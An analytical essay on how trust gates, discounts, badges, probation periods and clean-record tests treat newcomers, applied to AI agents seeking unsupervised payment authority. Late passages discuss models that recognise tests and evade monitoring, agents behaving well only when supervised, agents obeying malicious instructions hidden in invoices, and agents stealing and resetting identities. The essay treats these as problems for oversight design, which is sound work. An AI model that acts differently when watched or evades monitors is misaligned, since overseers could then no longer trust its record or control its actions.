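A novice at 80% of the budget got as many replies as an experienced worker at full price, so in this market the discount made up for having no record, at least in getting replies. These numbers are small, roughly 37 replies against 24 for novices at full price. The evidence that a discount helped novices more than experienced workers is clear only for opened applications, not for replies.

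In the site's own data, only 17% of novices (applicants with fewer than three completed jobs) bid below the budget. Ahmed and colleagues roughly estimate that a novice who always bid 20% below the budget would earn $596 in a year, compared with $297 for one who always asked for the full budget. The estimate assumes that every reply leads to a job, which is too optimistic, though this inflates both figures.

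The researchers ran a second experiment to study why novices hold back. They hired 481 novices from 37 low- and middle-income countries for a data-entry task. In a survey afterwards, 44% agreed that a client may take a new freelancer's low price as a sign of low quality. The researchers then told all of them about another job. Some also heard that its employer would not judge new freelancers' quality by their prices, some received private feedback on how their work compared with that of other novices, and some got both.

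Among applicants who received neither the reassurance about prices nor the feedback, 5.5% bid below the budget. The share rose to 20.5% with the reassurance alone, 14.4% with the feedback alone, and 19.0% with both. Feedback alone changed almost only the behaviour of good workers. About 21% of those with above-average work bid below the budget after receiving it, compared with 5% of the rest. Employers can learn something about quality from low bids, but only if novices know how good they are.

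Novices may be slow to discover the value of a discount by themselves. In a simulation, a perfectly rational novice with moderately pessimistic beliefs needed about 200 applications to become 80% sure that low bids help, which would take 20 months at the usual ten applications a month.

Part of the barrier in this market therefore lay in the newcomers' own beliefs. AI developers are less likely to make the same mistake, because they can hire people to set prices and run trials. But discounts may do less for them, because an agent can lose its customer far more money than it charges. Suppose incumbents charge $1.50 to process a payment and a newcomer offers 20% off, which saves the customer 30 cents. If the average payment is $500 and the customer expects the newcomer to lose one more payment in a thousand than an incumbent would, the extra expected loss is 50 cents, which is more than the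 discount. If the average payment is $100, the extra loss is only 10 cents and the newcomer gets the job. Newcomers can probably win low-stakes work with fairly small discounts, but they then have to hope that customers and gatekeepers count that work as evidence for higher-stakes work.

### A stricter badge on eBay

Discounts and first jobs apply where each customer decides for itself. eBay's badge for good sellers is closer to a formal gate, because sellers get it only if their record meets published thresholds. Until 2009, a "Powerseller" needed at least three months of steady sales, 98% positive feedback and high scores in buyers' detailed ratings. That September, eBay replaced the badge with "Top Rated Seller", which also set strict limits on low ratings and buyers' complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

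*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) found that a higher bar for badges temporarily encouraged new sellers to enter. It compared some 400 submarkets, such as digital cameras or lamps. The new rules were the same everywhere, but they removed less than 10% of badges in some submarkets and up to half in others. Where the drop in badged sellers was 10% larger, 1.2% more sellers entered over the first three months. The effect was about 0.7% when measured over six months, and it disappeared after that.

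The introduction to an earlier draft, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2019), gives 3% instead of 1.2%, but the draft's results table also shows 1.2%. The draft reports that the extra entry came mainly from the submarkets that lost the most badges. The monthly number of entrants rose by about 25% in the most affected fifth of submarkets, with no obvious change in the least affected fifth.

Hui and colleagues explain the increase with a model similar to Diamond's. Buyers cannot see quality, so they pay what they expect the goods to be worth. Suppose equal numbers of poor, middling and excellent sellers offer goods worth $2, $6 and $10 respectively. The old badge goes to both middling and excellent sellers, while the new one goes only to excellent sellers.

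| Seller | Price under the old badge | Price under the new badge |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $2 | $4 |
| Middling | $8 | $4 |
| Excellent | $8 | $10 |

Excellent sellers gain because they no longer share a badge with middling ones. Poor sellers gain too, because lacking a badge looks less bad when middling sellers also lack one. Only the middling sellers lose, and some will improve their service to win the badge back. The model predicts more entry at both ends of the quality range and less in the middle, so total entry could rise or fall.

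The best fifth of entrants were clearly better after the change, as the model predicted. The estimates for the worst entrants also pointed in the predicted direction but could have been chance. *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, nevertheless treats the extra entry of very poor sellers as a finding. This effect would be unwelcome among AI agents, because a strict gate could help bad agents by leaving them among many decent ones that had also failed to qualify.

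The encouraging result for newcomers depends on the fact that eBay sellers without a badge could still sell, which may not be true of agents below an AI gate. Sellers without a badge paid higher fees and appeared lower in search results, but they didn't need approval for each sale. If supervision makes agents below the payment gate too expensive to sell, newcomers gain nothing from being grouped with better agents.

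If customers do buy supervised agents, however, a stricter gate could help newcomers much as it did on eBay. Some incumbents' agents would lose their permission to act alone and would have to compete under supervision and pay for reviewers, as newcomers do. This helps newcomers only if some incumbents fail the stricter test. eBay mainly raised its quality requirements, and a seller with $1,000 of sales a month for three months already met the new badge's requirement of $3,000 a year. If the payment network instead doubled the required record to 60,000 tasks, the incumbent would need 0.6 days to meet it and the newcomer would need 300, so only the newcomer would face a significant delay.

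Of the entrants in the study, 86.7% already sold elsewhere on eBay and had moved into a new submarket. The most affected submarkets also attracted significantly more sellers who already had a badge from another submarket. The closest AI equivalent of these entrants is an established developer whose coding agent starts handling payments, not a new company. Hui and colleagues report similar results for sellers who were new to eBay, though such sellers seem to face higher costs of entry.

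In 2016, eBay dropped most buyer reports from the requirements for the same badge and measured things like fast shipping directly. Hui, Jin and Liu found that sales then became more concentrated among large sellers. For small firms, what a badge measures may matter as much as how strict it is.

### Agent services that nobody has used yet

Software agents already buy from one another on a small scale, and the cold-start problem also occurs in this trade. Most of the trade runs on x402, a standard that lets a program pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. Between March and August 2026, buyers made 66 million such payments, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent.

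Anyone can offer a service on x402, and simple popularity rankings are easy to fake. A dishonest seller can create thousands of fake buyers and pay itself through them, which is known as a Sybil attack. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the payments company Circle, proposes a rating that makes such attacks expensive.

Anduin starts from services that a buyer already pays. Suppose Anna's and Ben's agents both pay for the same translation service, and Ben's also pays for a weather service that Anna's has never tried. The translation service creates a path from Anna to the weather service, and the amounts paid along that path determine the weather service's rating for her. A fake buyer can get onto such a path only by paying real money to a service that Anna already uses. To reach the top of the rankings for all 813 buyers in the test, an attacker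 would have to spend about $8,300 under the best version of Anduin, compared with about $360 under a method that just counts buyers with overlapping purchases.

The same feature shuts out honest newcomers. A newly listed service has no path to Anna, and therefore no rating, until someone who shares another service with her, as Ben does, pays for it. A free trial, the usual remedy for a newcomer, doesn't help because it leaves no payment for Anduin to count. Ramji and colleagues suggest lists of approved services for buyers who have no history, but a new service has to wait for its first paying customer.

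Their test cannot show how serious this is, because it ranked only the 3,649 services that at least two buyers had paid within 90 days. Over the full five months, 50,390 services received at least one payment, though some of those it left out may have been fakes or experiments.

Anduin only rates services, so Anna's agent can still buy from an unrated one, but whether it does depends on how it chooses. A person browsing eBay might come across a seller without a badge further down the page, but an agent that picks only from a ranking of rated services will never try an unrated one. Buyers could program their agents to send a small share of purchases to unrated services. At a cent each, these trials would cost almost nothing unless a bad answer did damage, but most of the benefit would again go to other buyers.

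## Why newcomers may have to be trusted less

Customers often distrust newcomers because they know little about them. Even if nearly all newcomers were honest, customers would have another reason for distrust, because a seller that has cheated can drop its bad record and start again under a new name (an identity reset). Customers cannot tell this seller from a genuine newcomer, so if they treat newcomers well, they also treat returning cheats well. eBay keeps old comments attached when a member changes names, but *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) points out that the member can register again with a new email address.

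### Cooperation when names are free

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation can survive such resets. In their model, chance pairs up the members of a large population in every period, and each member either cooperates or cheats. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player cheats** | 2 | 0 |

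Cheating always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all cheat. After each period, some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Suppose 10% leave, so that a player stays ten periods on average. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is using it.

If players cannot change their names, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with those who behaved well in the last period, and cheats those who did not. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, if it is still there. With a 90% chance of staying, the expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain. Occasional mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key, do little harm. If players slip 1% of the time, the average payoff is still at least 0.98.

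If players can change names freely, they can escape this punishment by returning as newcomers, with whom everyone cooperates. The players could instead threaten that if anyone ever cheats, all of them will cheat from then on, but then one mistake would end cooperation permanently. A temporary threat fails too. If 1,000 players each cheat by mistake 1% of the time, there will be about ten mistakes per period, so the punishment would never end.

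Cooperation can survive if newcomers cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes cheat them. Someone who cheats and changes names then has to go through this again. In the example, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer loses roughly 1.05 in its first period and recovers half of that later by cheating other newcomers. Its expected payoff over its whole stay is 9.47, compared with 10 under full cooperation, so joining is still well worthwhile.

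In practice, dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of *Magic* playing cards who expected the person without a reputation to send a card first.

Their main theorem is that no equilibrium does substantially better than dues. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour.) The theorem applies to large populations with moderate turnover and a small but persistent rate of mistakes. The proof relies on established players having better prospects than newcomers, because otherwise they would cheat and start again. The most efficient way to create that difference is to let established players take something from newcomers. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains 1, so the gap widens by 3 while their combined payoff falls by only 1.

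Charging dues only to returning cheats would be fairer, but nobody can identify them. The players could waive dues after any period in which nobody cheated, but with 1,000 players and a 1% rate of mistakes, such a period would occur only about once in 23,000 periods.

This justifies gates for a reason unrelated to protecting incumbents, but it does not favour probation in particular. Friedman and Resnick note that slow starts, in which newcomers at first do only low-stakes work, are less efficient than dues paid to established players, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. A probation period for AI agents is a slow start of this kind. If newcomers offered a discount instead, the customer would at least benefit.

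The model also leaves out much of what matters for market entry. New players arrive at a fixed rate regardless of how high the dues are, and they do not offer lower prices or better products. In the model, every established player has paid dues, whereas an AI developer that entered the market before a gate existed may never have done so.

### Fees and once-only names

An entry fee can replace the initial period of lower trust. If every new name costs money, a cheater has to pay again each time they take one, so the others can trust newcomers from the first day. The organisers could share the proceeds among existing players so that no money is wasted, but then some people would stay just to collect their share, and those who expected to leave soon would not recover their fee.

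A fee also affects rich and poor players differently. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which money matters 100 times less to some players than to others. A rich player who could gain 1 by cheating has a 90% chance of still being there to pay the fee, so the fee must feel like a loss of about 1.11 to deter it. That means setting the fee at about 111. A poor player, who expects to earn 10 from its entire stay, would never join. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a large AI company from misconduct could keep out a small one.

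Their preferred solution is a once-only name. A trusted intermediary checks who a person is and issues that person a single name for, say, all eBay auctions. Others may treat anyone without such a name with suspicion, and newcomers who have one need not accept poor treatment at first. The intermediary can certify the name without learning what it is by using a cryptographic technique called blind signatures.

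Once-only names also have drawbacks. Somebody has to verify identities reliably, and people may borrow the identities of others. The intermediary that issues the names has a monopoly, because competing issuers would have to share information about who already has one. A name that covers more activities accumulates more history, which makes its owner more accountable but less private. The loss of privacy is a serious objection in a support group for people with AIDS, but a weaker one for a company that wants its agents to handle other people's payments.

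Models of credit lead to a similar choice between dues and fees. *Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) studies borrowers who can open new accounts without revealing who they are. Lending is possible if a new account can borrow very little and its limit rises as it repays, because a borrower who defaults has to start again at the low limit. That limit also hurts honest new borrowers. If an authority charges for accounts and returns the money to borrowers, more lending takes place at every stage of reputation. But borrowers in this model do not differ in wealth, so it leaves out those who cannot afford the fee.

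### Why a better reputation can be more tempting to abuse

In Friedman and Resnick's model, an established player can gain no more by cheating than a newcomer can. But in business, a good reputation brings larger jobs and therefore more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this to AI agents. It separates the level of a reputation (how good the ratings are) from its maturity (how much evidence supports them). An agent with a perfect score from three jobs has a high level but little maturity. Customers entrust more business to agents whose ratings are both good and well supported.

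Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 a month. It can work honestly and keep $60 of that as a fee, or steal $700 once and start again with almost no reputation. Gatta and colleagues chose these baseline rates in the simulations for illustration. If the agent values income one month away at 95% of income today, its future fees are worth $60/0.05 = $1,200, more than the $700 it could steal. If it values that income at only 90%, the fees are worth $600, so it gains more by stealing.

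Now let its reputation improve until customers entrust it with $2,000 a month. Both the fees and the possible theft double. For the patient agent, the advantage of honesty grows from $500 to $1,000. For the impatient one, the advantage of theft grows from $100 to $200. A better reputation therefore disciplines the agent if

$$\frac{f}{1-\beta} > \theta$$

where $f$ is the fee as a share of the business it handles, $\beta$ is the value today of one unit of income next period, and $\theta$ is the share it can steal. If the inequality runs the other way, a better reputation makes theft more tempting. The rule is accurate when reputations change slowly and the agent has put up no money. When they change quickly, temptation can rise over one range of reputation and fall over another.

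A developer with a long record has more to lose from misconduct, as argued earlier, but it may also have more to gain, especially if a gate raises its spending limit as the record grows. Capping the value of an agent's transactions reduces the possible theft more than it reduces the reward for honesty, at least if the agent can earn its fees on many small jobs.

### How long a probation period must last to deter misconduct

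A simplified version of this comparison shows what deterrence costs an honest newcomer. Suppose an agent past the gate earns 10 a month and values income one month away at 98% of income today. Staying honest is worth

$$\frac{10}{1-0.98} = 500$$

It could instead steal 200, lose its name, and start again with a probation period of $T$ months, during which it earns nothing. That plan is worth

$$200 + 0.98^{T} \times 500$$

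A twelve-month probation period is far too short, because stealing is still worth 592. The period must last 26 months for that value to fall slightly below 500. An honest newcomer has to wait just as long and loses about 204 by doing so.

Honest newcomers lose about as much by waiting as a thief could steal. Waiting deters a thief only if the thief loses at least as much by it as it stole, and nobody can make thieves wait without making honest newcomers wait too. Shapiro's newcomers were in the same position, since their initial loss equalled what a seller could save by careless work.

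| Possible theft | Probation needed | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 months | 57 |
| 100 | 12 months | 108 |
| 200 | 26 months | 204 |
| 400 | 80 months | 401 |
| 500 or more | No period is long enough | – |

A gentler probation doesn't avoid this cost. If newcomers could earn half the normal income while under supervision, probation would have to last 80 months to deter a theft of 200, and it would still cost them about 200. Poor detection raises the cost. If a single theft of 200 went unnoticed half the time, probation with no income would also have to last 80 months, and it would cost newcomers 401.

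A bond that the agent would lose if it stole can replace part of the wait. If the agent put up about 93 and earned interest on it, twelve months would be enough. The honest newcomer would then give up 108 instead of 204, provided it could raise the money cheaply.

By this reckoning, the newcomer's 150-day wait in the payment example would deter only thefts of less than 48, the income lost over five months. Preventing deliberate abuse followed by a reset would require either a much longer wait or something else for the agent or its owner to lose.

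### When entry costs improve the mix of newcomers

An entry cost may also change which firms decide to enter. Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordonez (2012), in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, model firms that choose before entry whether to invest in quality. Customers cannot see the investment, but they get public signals about each firm's quality over time. For an AI developer, the investment could be safety work before release. In the model, firms that don't invest do more harm than good, and they would make the whole market collapse if customers never learned anything about quality.

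Suppose the investment costs 100. Without an entry fee, careless firms enter until they can expect to earn nothing, while careful firms must expect to earn 100 to recover their investment. Now the regulator charges each entrant 50. A careless firm enters only if it can expect to earn 50, and a careful one only if it can expect 150. In general, with an investment cost $C$ and a fee $F$,

$$\frac{\text{expected earnings of a careless entrant}}{\text{expected earnings of a careful entrant}} = \frac{F}{C+F}$$

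The ratio has risen from zero to one third. Careless firms earn money only until customers find them out, so their prospects can be this good only if customers initially trust newcomers more, which requires a larger share of newcomers to be careful. The fee therefore discourages careless firms more than careful ones, and the firms that still enter get better prices from the start.

In Atkeson and colleagues' model, the fee's effect on total production depends on how customers learn which firms are good. If they learn from events that can happen only to bad firms, such as disasters, a higher fee raises both quality and production. If they learn from breakthroughs that only good firms achieve, the fee raises quality but immediately lowers production, though a small fee still does more good than harm. If they learn from a steady stream of noisy signals, a small fee raises both quality and production,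 while a large one reduces production. In the version published in 2015, Atkeson and colleagues conclude that entry taxes in their model always strengthen the incentive to invest and improve welfare.

Serious failures by AI agents resemble the model's disaster case, the one that most favours an entry cost. But good firms in that case never have disasters, while a careful developer's agent may occasionally fail.

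The result supports fees more clearly than it supports probation. The regulator in the model returns the fees to consumers, so society loses nothing directly, whereas nobody receives the income that a newcomer gives up during probation. Atkeson and colleagues count the time that good firms spend building a reputation as a social cost. Their model also has no market power or economies of scale, so it can show that a fee deters careless entrants, but not whether the remaining competition would be strong enough to restrain a few large AI developers.

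### Whether a developer can disappear

All of these arguments for dues depend on a cheat being able to return easily under a new name. For agents on open blockchain registries, this is largely true. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents and publishing reviews of them. By mid-May 2026, less than four months after its launch, the registries on three blockchains held 173,473 agent identities. A single transaction could create many identities, and one created 182. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the identities had a valid registration file that listed a service.

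Records on these registries are no more reliable than names. A typical review cost between 0.25 and 5.5 cents to post. Among agents rated on a 100-point scale, one perfect review would have raised the median agent's average above 90. Xiong and colleagues traced between 59% and 91% of reviewers to shared sources of funding, which suggests coordinated accounts, although unrelated people may sometimes get their first coins from the same place. Without these accounts' reviews, between 16% and 87% of rated agents would have had no reviews. A gate based on such scores would mainly hold back honest newcomers who refuse to buy reviews.

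A system can limit the possible damage instead of judging each new name. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system in which creating more fake identities cannot increase the total amount that honest agents are willing to risk on all of them combined. This makes starting over under a new name less profitable, without requiring a reliable score. But newcomers can use the system only to the extent that somebody is willing to take a risk on them.

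Developers are in a different position from anonymous agents. Gatta and colleagues argue that a conventional firm that misbehaves may face lawsuits, contractual penalties and exclusion from platforms, while whoever controls an anonymous agent may lose only a name. They have no data on how often developers start over under a new name. Their argument is plausible for a company that trains its own models, since changing its name would not hide its staff, investors or technology, and it could lose the customers of its other products.

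In the earlier example, if starting again under a new name cost the developer 200 or more, stealing 200 would not pay even without a probation period. If it cost 93, twelve months of probation would be enough, just as with the bond. A known developer may therefore need little or no probation for deterrence, even if it is new to the market.

Some newcomers have much less to lose. A deployer that rents a model and puts its own brand on an agent can close down and reopen cheaply. A young company with few assets may go bankrupt instead of paying for a large loss. Company registration is only roughly equivalent to a once-only name, because the same owners can set up another company. A gatekeeper would therefore have to check who the owners are.

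A permanent name doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Gatta and colleagues compared agents that had to start from nothing after misconduct with agents that kept their names and part of their records. Theft was generally profitable in more situations for the agents that kept their names, because they could continue to attract business. A large developer that cannot disappear but whose customers quickly forgive it may have less to fear from misconduct than a small one that would lose everything.

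The argument also assumes that someone makes a deliberate choice. A developer can decide to skip safety tests because it expects to escape the consequences, and the threat of losing business may deter it. The agent itself may or may not respond to such a threat, and accidents can happen even when the developer has every reason to be careful. If the payment network has verified a developer's owners and could hold them liable, the case for requiring 30,000 supervised tasks therefore depends mostly on how much those tasks reveal about the agent's safety.

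## How much safety a clean record shows

The payment network's requirement of 30,000 supervised tasks comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an agent completes $n$ independent tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that a task ends in a serious failure. If the tasks are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of $n$ clean tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the network accepts a 5% risk of passing an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Then

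$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. A limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks therefore requires about 30,000 clean tasks, or seven hours of work for the incumbent and 150 days for the newcomer.

The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would fail the test 19 times out of 20. The share of passing agents that are safe may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many unsafe agents take the test and how often they can retake it.

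### Safe agents that fail and unsafe agents that pass

Suppose the newcomer's agent has one serious failure in 20,000 tasks, half the rate that the network allows. Its chance of a clean run is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.22$$

so it fails the test 78% of the time. The test is this harsh because a single failure is enough to fail, and an agent this good still has 1.5 failures in 30,000 tasks on average.

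Now suppose the incumbent's agent is worse and is exactly at the limit of one in 10,000. It passes only 5% of attempts, but it handles 700,000 tasks a week, enough for 23 full attempts. Its chance of passing at least one is $1 - 0.95^{23}$, or about 69%.

If the count goes back to zero at each failure, the incumbent can abandon a spoiled attempt immediately, and its chance of passing within a week rises to about 98%. On average, an agent needs $\big((1-p)^{-n}-1\big)/p$ tasks to produce a clean run of $n$, which gives these waits:

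| Serious failures | Chance of passing one attempt | Incumbent's average wait | Newcomer's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 20 days | 28 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1.9 days | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 17 hours | 11 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 8 hours | 6 months |

When developers can retry without limit, the gate mostly measures how many tasks they handle. An incumbent whose agent fails twice as often as the network allows passes in 20 days on average, while a newcomer whose agent is 20 times safer needs six months.

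The network could fix much of this by counting every task, including those in failed attempts. After a week, an incumbent failing at the limit would have about 70 failures in 700,000 tasks, so its record would not look clean. The network could also allow one failure in a longer test. At most one failure in about 47,400 tasks gives the same 95% confidence, and an agent that fails once per 100,000 tasks on average would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%, but the newcomer would need 237 days to finish the test.

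### What driverless cars have shown

The rule of three became well known in the debate about driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used it to calculate how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

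Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. The second row of this table assumes that they really are 20% better and gives them an 80% chance of proving it:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

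Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the fatality rate of driverless cars before the public started using them. They recommended simulation, pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

Ten years later, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has driven almost exactly the distance in their first example. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about three, where human drivers would have had about 58). Waymo did this analysis itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal government. An independent study of about 50 million miles found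 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The 275 million miles figure is a minimum that assumes no deaths. Most of Waymo's evidence comes from miles it drove after it was allowed to operate, so a rule that required this much evidence in advance would have kept Waymo out too.

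Newer operators have much shorter records. In July 2026 Tesla announced 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, the rate of notable incidents is below about 7.9 per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so even if "notable" covered every injury, Tesla's cars could have had injury crashes at about twice the human rate.

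Tesla passed a million such miles by early September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). In December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that this total may include supervised driving. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how far the Cybercabs drove and how serious the crashes were.

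Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had only 105 cars in the summer of 2026. If they drove around the clock at 25 miles an hour, they could cover the 3.9 million miles needed for injuries in about two months, but the 275 million needed for deaths would take 12 years.

California requires much less than any of this. Completing its 50,000 test miles per stage without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. An average human driver would drive that far without an injury crash about 83% of the time. The low mileage requirement makes entry easier for newcomers, since ten cars averaging 160 miles a day would meet it in about a month. The test miles do show how often more common problems occur, such as the safety driver having to take over, but most of the evidence about serious crashes has to come from the safety case.

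### Evidence from before the first task

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objected that nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions. It is more realistic to ask how much safe driving adds to people's existing confidence in the car. The researcher warned that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

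Suppose an agent is either good, with one serious failure per 100,000 tasks, or bad, with one per 5,000. The network requires 95% confidence that the agent is good.

| Initial probability that the agent is good | Clean tasks needed | Newcomer's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27,000 | 135 days |
| 50% | 15,500 | 77 days |
| 90% | 3,900 | 20 days |

Convincing tests before release could therefore shorten the newcomer's wait from months to weeks. But someone has to decide how to set the initial probability. If the network bases it on how familiar the developer is, the incumbent gets a head start before anyone counts its tasks.

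### When clean tasks prove less than they seem to

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, despite the company's safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure six days earlier. In a separate incident, a Waymo had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were controlling traffic. Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it continued to carry passengers on other streets.

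The 271 million miles provide little evidence about this risk. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything does not appear in crash statistics.

The three cars in one closure also show why tasks may not be independent. The cars run similar software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Copies of an AI agent share faults in the same way. Suppose an agent processes invoices in batches of 100, each from a single supplier, and gets each batch either all right or all wrong. Its 30,000 clean tasks then amount to only 300 independent trials, which show that it fails on fewer than one batch in 100.

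This problem is probably worse for the incumbent's record than for the newcomer's. The incumbent's seven hours may include no month-end, no public holiday and no new type of fraud, while the newcomer's five months include several of each. A network could require a minimum period as well as a minimum number of tasks. If the minimum were 60 days, the newcomer would still wait 150 days, but that would be 2.5 times as long as the incumbent's wait instead of 500 times.

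A clean record also shows little about difficult tasks if most of the work was easy. Suppose 1% of payments are difficult, and the agent fails on one in 200 of those but never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is one in 20,000, well within the limit. If customers then give it harder work and difficult payments rise to 10% of the total, its overall failure rate becomes one in 2,000, although the agent has not changed. The supervised period would include only about 300 difficult payments, and 300 without a failure would show only that the failure rate on such payments is below one in 100.

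Passing the gate may change the conditions under which an agent earned its record. Once it can pay without approval, customers may give it larger invoices, and criminals have more reason to look for ways to deceive it. The agent may change as well. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove.

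The calculation also assumes that the supervisors notice every serious failure. If they catch only half, 30,000 apparently clean tasks show only that the failure rate is below one in 5,000, rather than one in 10,000. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the limit rises to about one in 1,400.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. In late 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that some newer models showed more signs of knowing when they were being tested, and that some models had become better at evading certain kinds of monitoring. This does not mean that such models misbehave whenever nobody is watching. But supervised tasks are evidence about unsupervised ones only if the agent acts the same way in both, and an agent that must ask for approval before every payment can easily tell that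 it is being supervised. If it behaves well only under supervision, 300,000 clean tasks would be no better evidence of how it acts unsupervised than 30,000.

Random audits avoid part of this problem because the agent cannot know in advance which payments the network will check. But they take longer to catch misuse at a small developer. If an agent misuses one unsupervised payment in 1,000 and the network audits a tenth of all payments, the audits would find about ten cases a day at the incumbent but only one every 50 days at the newcomer.

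### A limit that no record can raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues from some of these weaknesses that an agent's record may help decide how much of its permitted authority is active, but should never raise the limit on that authority.

In their design, a user who gives an agent authority fixes a ceiling $B$, the set of all effects that the agent may ever cause under this grant. Only part of it is active at first. If the agent's record or its current task suggests a new level, $P^{\text{prop}}$, the system activates only what also lies within the ceiling:

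$$P = P^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

Suppose a user authorizes an agent to read invoices, prepare payments and pay known suppliers up to $1,000 at a time. The system at first lets the agent only read and prepare, then lets it pay as well after a clean period. If the system later proposes raising the limit to $5,000 because of the agent's excellent record, the limit stays at $1,000 until the user issues a new grant. Reducing the agent's authority requires no evidence.

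The ceiling exists because reliability and security are different things. An agent that has handled thousands of ordinary invoices correctly may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in the next one. The agent also helps produce the test results and task histories in its record, so it has some influence over evidence that would increase its own power. Zhang and Zhang accept such evidence for adjustments below the ceiling. For a stronger security guarantee, they require something the agent cannot produce itself, such as an independent evaluation or a new signature from a person.

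An agent provably cannot exceed its ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every protected action and never underestimates what the action will do. Such a monitor is difficult to build, and the design has not yet been tested in practice. The agent could also still do harm below the ceiling, for example by paying the wrong supplier $1,000 many times. Users have to choose the ceiling themselves, and one that is too low interrupts useful work.

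Setting the same ceiling for every developer would limit what an incumbent could gain from a long record. A newcomer that had qualified for $1,000 payments would have the same authority as a rival with a hundred times its history. But the design doesn't require equal ceilings. Users will probably look at an agent's record before they issue a new grant, and they may give more authority to a developer they know.

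### Learning about an agent and limiting losses

Besides providing information about an agent, a probation period can deter misconduct, though a developer that cannot easily disappear may need little or no probation for that purpose. Probation also limits losses while the agent is still unknown, because supervisors can stop a bad payment before it goes out. The design of the gate would depend on whether the network's main aim is to limit losses or to learn about the agent.

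Suppose a serious failure costs $10,000, a review costs $2, and reviewers catch every failure. Reviewing a payment is then worth the cost only if the chance of a failure is above one in 5,000. The newcomer needs 15,000 clean tasks, which take 75 days, to show that its failure rate is below that level. Further reviews still give the network some information, but they probably cost more than the losses they prevent. If a failure cost $100,000 instead, reviews would be worthwhile until the rate fell below one in 50,000, and the newcomer would need 150,000 clean tasks, or about two years, to show that it had.

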